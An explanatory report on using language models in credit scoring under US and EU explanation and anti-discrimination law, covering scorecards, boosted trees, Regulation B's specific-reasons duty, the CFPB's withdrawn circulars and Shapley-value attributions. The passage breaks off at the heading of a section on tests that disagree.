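# Credit scoring with language models under US and EU explanation and anti-discrimination law

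## How lenders score applicants and where language models enter

Credit scoring turns what a lender knows about applicants into numbers that rank them by their risk of default, or failure to repay. Lenders have done this for decades with fairly simple statistics, and large language models are a recent addition. The European Banking Authority's survey of banks, the *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), defines such a model in its glossary as a large neural network that learns from massive text datasets and produces its output by predicting the most relevant words. These models are not obviously suited to predicting whether someone will repay a loan, and few lenders seem to use them for that. They can still enter a lending decision at several points, and the legal difficulties depend on which.

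As of December 2026, lenders in the United States and the European Union have three duties, whatever model they use. They must tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, in some cases only on request. They must not discriminate unlawfully, for instance by refusing a loan because of the applicant's race or sex. Lenders under a banking supervisor must also show that their scoring models are sound, which means that competent people developed and tested the models and continue to monitor them.

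### From application to decision

A loan applicant states their income, job, housing costs and the amount they want to borrow. The lender buys a credit report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of who borrowed what and who paid on time. Software condenses this information into a few characteristics, such as credit utilisation, which is the share of the applicant's card limits already in use, and the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. A model turns the characteristics into a score, and the lender compares the score with a cut-off.

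A fraud check or a fixed rule, such as a minimum income, stops some applications before they get that far. Others go to a human underwriter, especially when the loan is large or the score falls near the cut-off. Months or years later, the lender learns which borrowers repaid and fits its next model to those outcomes, without knowing whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The oldest kind of model still in wide use is the scorecard, which gives points for each characteristic and adds them up. Take an invented applicant for a personal loan, at a lender whose cut-off is 600:

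| Characteristic | The applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base | same for everyone | 250 |
| Credit utilisation | 82% of card limits in use | 40 |
| Recent missed payment | one, four months ago | 60 |
| Age of oldest account | six years | 70 |
| Recent credit inquiries | three in the past year | 55 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 24% | 100 |
| Total | | 575 |

The applicant is 25 points short, and the lender refuses. The 60 points are not a reward for missing a payment: an applicant with a clean record would have earned more on that line. (An inquiry, on the line for recent credit inquiries, is a lender's request to see the report because the applicant has asked for credit.)

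The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that fits a weight to each characteristic so that the weighted sum tracks the odds of repayment in past loans. If *p* is the probability of repayment and *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the five characteristics, the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₅*x*₅

The lender then converts this scale to convenient whole numbers. Suppose every 20 points double the odds of repayment, and applicants at the cut-off of 600 repay with odds of 30 to 1. At 575, the odds are lower by a factor of 2^(25/20), or about 2.4, which makes them roughly 12.6 to 1. About 7 in 100 applicants at 575 would default, compared with about 3 in 100 at the cut-off. The lender therefore expects about 93 of every 100 people like this applicant to repay, but it refuses them because, at its interest rate, the losses on the other seven would be too large.

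The score's most important feature for the law is that it adds up separate points for each factor. Forty points for utilisation count the same whatever the rest of the application looks like, so anyone with the table can see where the applicant lost points. Lenders compute their reasons for refusing applicants in the same way.

### Boosted trees, and how to tell whether a model ranks well

Many lenders now use gradient-boosted trees instead of a scorecard or alongside one. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. For example, the first question might be whether utilisation is above 70%, and if it is, the next might be whether the oldest account is younger than three years. The boosting algorithm builds one tree, builds another to reduce the first tree's errors, adds a small fraction of that correction to the prediction, and repeats this hundreds of times.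 Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combined four boosted models with a neural network to predict default on consumer loans. The deepest of the four had 500 trees, each up to eight questions deep.

When questions are nested like that, a missed payment no longer carries a fixed number of points. It might count heavily against an applicant whose cards are nearly full and hardly at all against one with twenty uneventful years of credit history. The lender gets a probability of default but no points for each input. To approximate them, it needs feature attribution, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs after the fact.

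Lenders accept this because trees tend to rank applicants better. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of defaulters a model correctly flags against the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. Equivalently, the AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen past borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

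Pratama and Tseng tested their combined model on 6,517 applications, of which 1,422 had ended in default and 5,095 had not. The AUC of 0.954 means that the model rated the default as riskier in about 95% of the roughly 7.2 million possible pairs of one default and one non-default. Accuracy would have been a poor measure here, since a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 78% of the time on these data. The AUC probably overstates the model's ability, because the inputs included the loan's internal grade and interest rate, which a lender normally sets after judging the risk.

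A good AUC also doesn't determine the cut-off, the predicted probability of default above which a lender refuses an applicant. The combined model's AUC was 0.014 higher than the best single model's. But at the 36% cut-off Pratama and Tseng chose, it missed only six fewer of the 1,422 defaults than a tuned random forest, an older method that averages many separate decision trees. They put the saving at under 2% of cost-weighted losses.

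### Three uses of a language model

In direct scoring, the use that departs furthest from the scorecard, the language model's output is itself the score or the decision. In this report, "language-model scorer" means a system that works this way.

 Its first practical problem is that an application is a row in a table, whereas a language model takes text. Converting one into the other goes by the name of serialisation, and there are many ways to do it. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, compared several on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. In the plainest, JSON, the invented applicant becomes a list of names and values:

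> {credit utilisation: 82%, recent missed payment: 4 months ago, age of oldest account: 6 years, recent credit inquiries: 3, debt-to-income ratio: 24%}

A format called GReaT strings the same items together as "credit utilisation is 82%, recent missed payment is 4 months ago" and so on. Another, LIFT, writes ordinary sentences. With an instruction in front and a question behind, the LIFT version makes a complete prompt:

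> You assess applications for personal loans. The applicant is using 82% of their card limits and missed a payment four months ago. Their oldest account is six years old, lenders have made three inquiries about them in the past year, and 24% of their monthly income goes to debt payments. Is this applicant a good or a bad credit risk? Answer Good or Bad.

A lender can calculate a score from a language model's token probabilities without having the model generate an answer. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software can look up the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Suppose the model assigns 0.36 to "Good", 0.24 to "Bad" and the rest to other tokens. Rescaling the two probabilities so that they sum to one gives a score of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.60. The lender can use such scores to rank applicants, compute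 an AUC and set a cut-off, as with a scorecard. But a score of 0.60 does not guarantee that 60 in 100 applicants with that score will repay, and only a comparison with real outcomes could show whether they do.

Azime and colleagues used the same token likelihoods, but only to pick the likelier answer. Adding two to eight solved cases to the prompt generally helped. Without such examples, none of their ten models beat a plain logistic regression on JSON input, and results varied with the input format. The general-purpose models among the ten were Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which date from 2024. Their published templates list the sample applicant's age and sex first. The prompt above leaves both out, but nothing about a text prompt prevents someone from adding them.

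In the second use, extraction, a language model turns payslips, tax documents or months of bank transactions with cryptic labels into inputs for another model, which does the scoring. Suppose the invented applicant earns 4,000 a month and pays 960 towards debts, which gives the ratio of 24%. The language model wrongly classifies a regular transfer of 400 to a sibling as a loan repayment, so the ratio rises to 34% and the applicant loses points. The scorecard's arithmetic is still correct. If the lender gives the debt-to-income ratio as a reason for refusal, that reason matches the score but misdescribes the applicant's finances.

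A language model can also write up the reasons for a decision another model has already made. Pratama and Tseng built such a system on top of their trees. They computed attributions with two common methods, SHAP and LIME, averaged the results and gave the four most influential factors, each with its direction, to Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. They also included the predicted probability and the applicant's profile in the prompt, and asked for two or three sentences that named at least three factors and contained no jargon or numerals. The language model in this setup cannot change who gets the loan, but it can change what the applicant is told about the decision. In one case that Pratama and Tseng audited, the text presented three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it.

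A lender could combine these. A language model could extract the debt-to-income ratio, boosted trees could score the application, and a language model could draft the letter. The scoring would then be conventional, but one of its inputs and the letter would be generated text.

### What lenders have adopted

Direct scoring with language models appears to be rare, at least among large European banks. Between May and August 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the biggest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 of them. Ten used AI for credit scoring, but none reported using generative AI for it, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). The banks cited development time, cost and trustworthiness, and preferred systems built specifically for creditworthiness to general-purpose ones. They mostly used models based on decision trees, according to *AI's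 impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), which reported on the same workshops. People still made most credit decisions, though some small retail loans went through automatically.

Singh and colleagues rightly warn against generalising from 13 banks that described their own practice. Still, the absence of generative scoring among them is more informative than the sample size suggests. The ECB chose the banks from those that had already reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection, which if anything made it more likely to find generative scoring. The ten with AI credit scoring also made up about two thirds of all the large euro-area banks that reported having such a system in production. The finding is weaker evidence of current practice, because the workshops ended more than a year ago and obstacles such as cost and development effort tend to shrink as models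 improve.

Banks have quickly adopted language models for other work. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reported that 92% of EU banks deployed some form of AI, and that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose AI or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) in consumer-facing processes. The common uses were fraud alerts, help for call-centre staff, self-service guidance and digital assistants. The EBA lists credit scoring as a use of AI in general, but not among the main uses of general-purpose AI. In a February 2026 speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Pedro Machado, an ECB representative on its Supervisory Board, similarly named IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line support as the three main areas for generative AI.

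It is unclear how many lenders use language models to extract information from applicants' documents or write the reasons for a decision, because neither the EBA nor Machado counts those uses. The EBA's list does include "summarising & obtaining insights from documentation" and drafting legal and support documents. A bank that already uses models for that work is close to having them read an applicant's bank statements or draft a refusal letter.

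Broader surveys of AI use can give the wrong impression of how many lenders use language models. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of industry respondents were using AI for credit risk modelling, but that figure includes pilots and does not separate language models from boosted trees. The meaning of "AI" in such surveys is also imprecise. Singh and colleagues noted in November 2025 that it was still unclear whether logistic regression, the method behind the ordinary scorecard, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act.

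Newer British evidence points the same way on autonomy, though it is not specific to credit. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of the sector that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority, and about 100 firms completed it. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that 80% of them had deployed AI agents and 2% gave those agents a high degree of autonomy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances, which is a problem for lenders that have to vouch for their models. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported in April that the British authorities'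 joint forum with industry would examine credit assessment as one of several new "edge cases" for AI.

The ECB, EBA and Bank of England figures do not cover American lenders, and the ECB's workshops did not include online non-bank lenders. Those firms may well have adopted language models faster.

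## The duty to give specific reasons in US law

A US lender that refuses a loan must either tell the applicant why or tell them that they have a right to ask. This rule dates from the 1970s, when a bill added it to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which also bans discrimination in lending. According to a White House file in the Ford Library (1976), the bill required lenders to answer an application within 30 days and to give specific reasons for a refusal if the applicant asked for them.

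Under ECOA's section on reasons, 1691(d), a statement of reasons is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken" (U.S. Code, 2020). Most of the detail is in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the Act, and in the CFPB's official commentary on that regulation. Section 706(e) of ECOA shields lenders from civil liability for what they do in good faith in line with the commentary, according to the introduction in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

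### When a lender owes a notice

The duty arises when a lender takes an "adverse action". In the U.S. Code, the term covers denying an application, withdrawing credit already granted, changing the terms of an existing loan or account, and refusing to lend substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that the applicant requested. Regulation B narrows this definition in section 1002.2, as published by the CFPB. A lender that offers 6,000 to someone who asked for 10,000 has not taken adverse action if the applicant accepts the smaller loan. Cutting one customer's credit limit is an adverse action, but cutting the limit on a whole class of accounts is not, and neither is refusing a type of loan that the lender doesn't offer.

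A conversation can also trigger the duty. Asking about interest rates is not an application, but a lender treats an inquiry as one if it evaluates information about the person, decides against them and tells them so. The commentary gives the example of a lender that tells a consumer it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy in their record. The commentary makes no exception for conversations with a language model, so a bank's chatbot could turn someone down before any employee knew that there was an application.

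The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An application is complete once the lender has everything it normally considers. If the lender makes a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't take up, it has 90 days from the counteroffer to notify the applicant of the adverse action. An adverse action notice must be in writing and include the lender's name and address, the action taken, the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance, and a short statement of ECOA's ban on discrimination.

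The lender can give its reasons in the same letter, or it can tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them and then answer a request within 30 days. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally. Business applicants with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

### What makes a reason specific

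Regulation B requires the statement to be specific and give the principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. So the lender in the invented example can't just write "your score was 575 and our cut-off is 600", although that is true.

The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons. According to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, but the lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason.

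The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scorecard gives points for the age of the applicant's car and those points led to the refusal, the lender has to write "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repayment. If the invented applicant has changed jobs three times in two years but the scorecard has no line for job changes, the lender may not give them as a reason, however plausible that would sound.

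ECOA notices are meant to make underwriting transparent and protect applicants against discrimination, according to *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. These purposes explain why the rule is so strict about the reasons lenders give. If lenders could give any plausible reason, they could easily conceal an unlawful one, and applicants might spend a year fixing something that never counted against them.

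The rule does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This does little harm for most scorecard factors, since it is obvious, for example, that a missed payment counts against an applicant. It does more harm when the lender has its facts wrong. In the earlier example, a language model misread bank transfers, which raised the applicant's debt-to-income ratio from 24% to 34%. The lender can give "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason without stating the 34% figure, so the applicant has no way to spot the mistake.

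Some states are going further. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers the data that AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct it. Under a rule like this, the applicant should be able to see the 34% and dispute it.

### Calculating the principal reasons

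For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and ranks the shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or from all applicants. Here are both calculations for the invented applicant, with invented averages:

| Characteristic | The applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
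|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 40 | 62 | 22 | 75 | 35 |
| Recent missed payment | 60 | 66 | 6 | 110 | 50 |
| Age of oldest account | 70 | 68 | none (2 above) | 85 | 15 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 55 | 60 | 5 | 68 | 13 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 100 | 96 | none (4 above) | 92 | none (8 above) |
| Total, with the base of 250 | 575 | 602 | 27 | 680 | 105 |

Measured against people who narrowly passed, the applicant's main problem is utilisation, by a wide margin, followed by the missed payment and the inquiries. Measured against everyone, the missed payment comes first, then utilisation, the age of the oldest account and the inquiries. The lender could therefore send either of these lists:

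> Share of card limits in use; recent missed payment; number of recent credit inquiries.

> Recent missed payment; share of card limits in use; age of oldest account; number of recent credit inquiries.

Both lists are lawful, though they come from the same scorecard and the same application. Account age appears in only one, because the applicant does slightly better on it than the typical borderline borrower. The missed payment drops down the list because people just above the cut-off average only 66 points on that line. Many of them presumably have a recent missed payment too, so it barely sets this applicant apart.

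The comparison with borderline borrowers is probably more useful to someone who wants to reapply, since they can pay down a card but can't undo a missed payment. But raising the applicant's utilisation points to the borderline average of 62 would bring their total to only 597, three points short of approval. Regulation B doesn't require the reasons to show applicants how to get approved.

These calculations subtract points, which boosted trees and language models don't assign. Shapley values, a feature-attribution method, extend the same kind of subtraction to models without points. A lender that uses such a method has to rely on a further sentence in the commentary, which accepts any method with results "substantially similar" to those of either described method. It is unclear how this applies to a model without points, because neither described method produces a result to compare with.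 Even on a scorecard, the two methods can give different top reasons. The sentence clearly gives lenders some choice of method, but they must still describe accurately what the model scored.

With a language-model scorer, it isn't even obvious what the factors are. Azime and colleagues found that their models' results varied with input format. Suppose an application fails as a JSON list but would have passed as a paragraph of ordinary sentences. Nothing in the applicant's record explains the difference, so a letter that gives utilisation as the reason is at best partly true. The commentary has no category for this kind of cause because it can't arise with a scorecard.

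A lender in this position would at least want to know exactly what input the model received. The record-keeping rules generally require lenders to keep applications for 25 months, but a lender that makes credit decisions mechanically may keep only the information it entered into the system. For a language-model scorer, that should mean the applicant's data as they appeared in the prompt, though a prudent lender would keep the whole prompt, including its instructions and formatting.

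### What the FCRA adds

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates credit bureaus and the businesses that use their reports. Under the U.S. Code, a lender that takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a credit report must notify the consumer, disclose the numerical credit score it used, and list the key factors that lowered that score. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the list can include up to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries.

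These key factors resemble ECOA's principal reasons, but they explain the credit score rather than the lender's decision. Suppose the lender also bought a bureau score and used it in its decision. The bureau's formula might have lowered the applicant's score mainly for a short credit history, while the lender refused because of utilisation and the missed payment. The letter then needs both lists, since under the commentary, the key factors cannot substitute for the lender's own reasons. If the lender refused because a credit report showed unpaid debts, the letter has to name the unpaid debts, not just mention that the lender used a credit report.

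Which disclosures an applicant gets depends on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), which covers a Federal Reserve warning about the use of rent and employment records in underwriting, makes this point about rental history. If a lender buys the history from a credit bureau, the FCRA applies. If the applicant uploads bank statements and a language model picks out the rent payments, the information comes from the applicant, so the disclosures for credit reports don't apply and the applicant receives only ECOA's reasons. Language models make these documents cheap for lenders to read, and as lenders use more of them, more applicants will receive only ECOA's reasons.

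### Is a prompted language model a "credit scoring system"?

A lender could use a general-purpose language model without training it on any of its own loans, giving it the prompt about card limits and missed payments from the earlier example. The lender could then score applicants by the model's token probabilities and refuse everyone below a cut-off. The wording of section 1002.2 of Regulation B leaves some room to argue about whether this is a credit scoring system or a judgmental system.

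The section first defines a credit scoring system broadly, as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction". The prompted model fits that description well enough. Nobody exercises discretion, and reading off probabilities gives practically the same score each time. But the regulation then sets four conditions for an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system, which for short can be called a validated system:

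1. It rests on data from an empirical comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its purpose in development was to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
3. Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it loses predictive ability.

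A system that does not meet these conditions is judgmental. The prompted model seems to fail the first, because anything it has learned about borrowers comes from general text and not from comparing the outcomes of a sample of loan applicants. Whether it meets the second is more debatable. A software company built the model for general use, but the lender could argue that the "system" is the model, the prompt and the cut-off together, and that it assembled them to judge credit.

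The lender could test the model on thousands of its past loans, find a good AUC and repeat the test every year. That would go a long way towards meeting the third and fourth conditions, but it wouldn't change what the system is based on. Putting a few solved cases in the prompt doesn't help much either, since the two to eight that Azime and colleagues used are hardly a statistical sample.

A lender may buy a system from someone else or build one from several lenders' pooled data. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* then requires the lender to validate the system on its own data when those become available. A vendor's language model fine-tuned on pooled loan outcomes might therefore qualify, though the off-the-shelf model almost certainly doesn't.

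The prompted model is therefore better classified as a judgmental system, even though no human supervises it case by case. The Federal Reserve (2010) read the rule the same way in testimony, stating that any system that does not qualify as validated is judgmental. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B*, a guide for practitioners, agrees and adds that automating decisions with such a system is legal.

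There is some reason to call a prompted language model a judgmental system. A Federal Reserve report on credit scoring describes judgmental systems as relying on loan officers' experience to determine which factors predict repayment and how to weigh them. Statistical systems use automated procedures to do this. A prompted language model is automated, but its output also depends on general associations about good borrowers, learned from sources other than the lender's loan records.

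Whether a system counts as validated or judgmental matters most for age. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a validated system may use age as a predictive variable, provided that age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over. In a judgmental system, the lender may consider age only to assess some other "pertinent element of creditworthiness", and only case by case. For example, the lender may ask whether an applicant close to retirement will have enough income until the loan matures, but it can't refuse someone because they are 60.

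A lender that writes "the applicant is 60 years old" into the prompt would struggle to show that its model respected that limit, because the model returns only a number and doesn't show how it used the age. The safe course is to leave age out, and BankersOnline points out that the definition of a validated system then no longer matters. Similarly, a lender using a judgmental system may consider that income comes from public assistance only to assess a pertinent element, such as how long the payments will last. The source of income is harder to leave out if the prompt includes raw bank transactions, which often show benefit payments by name.

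Whether the model counts as a credit scoring system or a judgmental system matters less for the reasons the lender must give. The comment on credit scoring limits those reasons to factors the system actually scored, while the comment on judgmental systems limits them to factors actually reviewed by "the person making the decision". No human makes the decision here, but Regulation B's definition of a person includes corporations, so the phrase could mean the lender. The comment on credit scoring could also be read to cover every mechanical system, validated or not, because it omits the words "empirically derived". That seems the more natural reading for a model that produces a score.

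Applicants are entitled to an accurate account of the factors that mattered most, whether or not the lender's system counts as credit scoring. The classification matters more to the lender, because the two methods of comparing points appear only in the comments on credit scoring. A lender whose system falls outside those comments has no approved calculation to rely on. It also can't list everything in the prompt on the theory that the model "reviewed" it all, since the reasons must be the principal ones.

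Many lenders would have an underwriter review borderline cases, and the commentary covers this arrangement. If the lender refuses an applicant on the model's score alone, the reasons must come from the model. If the applicant passes the model but an underwriter then refuses them, the reasons must come from the underwriter's review, even if both considered the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the underwriter then refuses the applicant, the letter must draw on both the model and the review.

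### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars, which are published statements of how it reads the law. Under Circular 2022-03, of June 2022, lenders that use complex algorithms must still give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, according to the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*.

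In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that a lender using an AI model could tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample letters only if that item specifically and accurately indicated the principal reason. It also ruled out broad or vague reasons that obscured the real ones. If a language model read an applicant's transactions and lowered their score for frequent overdrafts, "information in your bank account" would presumably have been too vague.

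On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gave general grounds unrelated to AI. The agency wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It was also cutting back enforcement, so it needed less guidance, and it saw no reason to protect lenders or consumers who had relied on documents that were not binding. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars, along with the 2022 circular that set up the circular system.

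The withdrawal of the circulars did not end the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from ECOA and section 1002.9 of Regulation B. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Withdrawing them did not change the statute, the regulation or the official commentary. The CFPB has since amended parts of Regulation B and its commentary, effective 21 July 2026, but the Federal Reserve's copy still contains the comments on accurate reasons and a comment that applies the Act to all methods of credit evaluation. A lender therefore still has no exception to rely on if it argues that its model is too complex to explain.

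The withdrawal of the 2023 circular helped lenders somewhat. Regulation B requires specific reasons, but the commentary also accepts a label as short as "length of residence", which leaves room to argue about how broad a label can be. The circular had supported the applicant's side of that argument. Lenders may also feel less pressure from the CFPB, which has said that it will not prioritise action against firms that depart from withdrawn guidance. But state attorneys general, banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can also act, and applicants can sue. In 2025, Massachusetts reached a settlement with the student lender Earnest over its automated underwriting.

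### Whether the rule is flexible enough for AI

The lending industry usually argues that Regulation B already accommodates AI, and lenders can cite much of its text in support. The regulation prescribes no method for selecting reasons and no minimum number of them. Lenders need not explain how a factor worked, and they may name factors whose connection with repayment is unclear. On this view, a lender with a complicated model needs a sensible attribution method and a well-written list of reasons, and new rules would mostly discourage models that could approve people whom a scorecard rejects.

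Consumer advocates reply that the flexibility applies to the choice of method and was never meant to loosen the accuracy requirement. They also object that applicants learn much less from a bare label when the model is complex. On a scorecard, a missed payment always lowers the score. In a model where its effect depends on a dozen other inputs, "recent missed payment" may be accurate and still leave the applicant with little idea of how the missed payment affected the decision. And if several acceptable methods produce different reasons, a lender can pick the one with the least awkward results.

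The industry is right that nothing in the regulation excludes a language model, but the advocates have the stronger argument about accuracy. Letting lenders choose between the commentary's two comparisons does little harm with a scorecard, because the points are exact and anyone with the table can check them. With a language-model scorer, the lender first has to find out which parts of the prompt moved the score. If it can't, Regulation B gives it no way to say so in the letter, and it can lawfully refuse the applicant only if it guesses the reasons correctly.

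The American Bar Association's article sensibly advises lenders that buy AI models to revise their contracts so that they can vet the models. But a lender that rents access to a general-purpose model may not have the bargaining power to get such terms. Even with full access, the lender would see billions of numerical weights rather than a table of points.

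## When an explanation matches the model

Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately what it scored. Machine-learning researchers call much the same property faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model behaved on a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega use this definition in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) and argue that the commentary on Regulation B requires faithfulness in this sense.

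A letter can have other good qualities without being faithful. It is plausible if a reasonable reader would believe it, even if it cites job changes that were not used in the scorecard. An explanation method is stable if it gives nearly identical applicants the same reasons, even if it gives every applicant the reason "recent missed payment". Advice to pay down a credit card may be useful to an applicant who was refused for some other reason. Plausibility causes the most trouble because people tend to judge the other qualities by it. Pratama and Tseng argue that a fluent but ungrounded account of a credit decision is more persuasive than the correct one.

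### Shapley values on a scorecard

Feature attribution always compares the applicant with a baseline, such as the average borrower just above the cut-off. Shapley values divide the difference between the two scores among the inputs. Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the inputs in a set *S* have the applicant's values and all other inputs have the values of people in the comparison group. With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

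φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in the score when *i* switches from the baseline to the applicant's value. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when *i* switches, taken over every order in which the inputs can be switched one at a time.

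Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Only this formula satisfies all four conditions listed in *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026). The values add up to the whole difference. Two inputs with the same effect in every combination get the same value, and an input that never changes the score gets zero. Finally, if a lender adds two models together, the combined model's Shapley values are the sums of the two models' values.

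On a scorecard the formula becomes very simple. Switching utilisation from the baseline to the applicant's value changes the total by the applicant's points minus the group's average points, whatever the other lines contain. The second bracket is therefore the same for every *S*, and since the weights sum to one,

φᵢ = applicant's points − average points

For utilisation, the attribution is 40 − 62 = −22 against borrowers just above the cut-off and 40 − 75 = −35 against all applicants. These are the shortfalls from the earlier table with a minus sign, so the commentary's two methods are the same attribution with different baselines.

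Explanations of boosted-tree scores also depend on the baseline, the set of profiles an applicant is compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the leading factor behind a poor score changes with the baseline, even though the applicant's record and the model stay the same. Both explanations can be faithful because each correctly describes a different comparison. A lender should therefore choose its baseline before it sees the results.

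### Factors that matter only together

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a model that refuses applicants only if their utilisation is high and they recently missed a payment. The invented applicant has both problems, and the baseline borrower has neither. Write 1 for refusal and 0 for approval:

| Applicant's values used for | Model's output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Utilisation only | 0 |
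| Missed payment only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

If utilisation switches first, the output stays at 0 until the missed payment switches too and changes it to 1. In the opposite order, switching utilisation changes the output. Averaging the two orders gives each factor a Shapley value of one half.

A simpler method removes one factor at a time. The model approves the application if either the high utilisation or the missed payment is removed, so each factor gets full responsibility, an effect of 1. The two effects add up to 2, although there was only one refusal. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses a game of the same form to prove that removal effects need not add up to the outcome.

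With only two factors, the letter would name both under either method. The choice of method matters when there are more factors than the letter lists. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, high utilisation and a short credit history together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Separately, a delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Utilisation and credit history each get a Shapley value of 2, so a letter with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit bureau had misreported utilisation, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

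This lender could simply list all four factors, which Regulation B allows. That way out disappears when a model has hundreds of inputs.

Removing factors one at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model applies a penalty if an applicant has either of two problems, and this applicant has both. Removing one leaves the penalty in place, so the method assigns no effect to either problem. Shapley values again assign half the penalty to each, which is the better answer here.

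Regulation B doesn't specify which calculation identifies a "principal reason". An applicant told that they were refused because of missed payments will probably assume that they would have been accepted without them, which favours testing each factor by removing it. But that assumption is wrong when two problems are each enough for a refusal, because removing one doesn't change the decision. A careful lender would run both calculations and treat a factor as principal if it ranks high on either, though this may produce more candidates than the lender can sensibly list in a letter.

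### Changes that would win approval

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application, usually the smallest one, that would have led to approval. The invented applicant needs 25 more points. If the original scorecard gives 65 points for utilisation below 40%, instead of the 40 points the applicant received, then "you would have been approved with less than 40% of your card limits in use" is a correct counterfactual, and one the applicant can act on.

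It may not identify the main reason for the refusal. Compared with all applicants, this applicant lost more points on the missed payment than on utilisation. Or suppose the scorecard gave 125 points instead of 100 for a debt-to-income ratio below 10%. Paying off most of their loans would then also bring the applicant to 600. But their current ratio earned more points than average under both of the commentary's comparisons, so it helped them. A letter that gave "debt-to-income ratio" as a reason for refusal would be wrong, even though improving the ratio would have won approval.

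### Three tests that disagree

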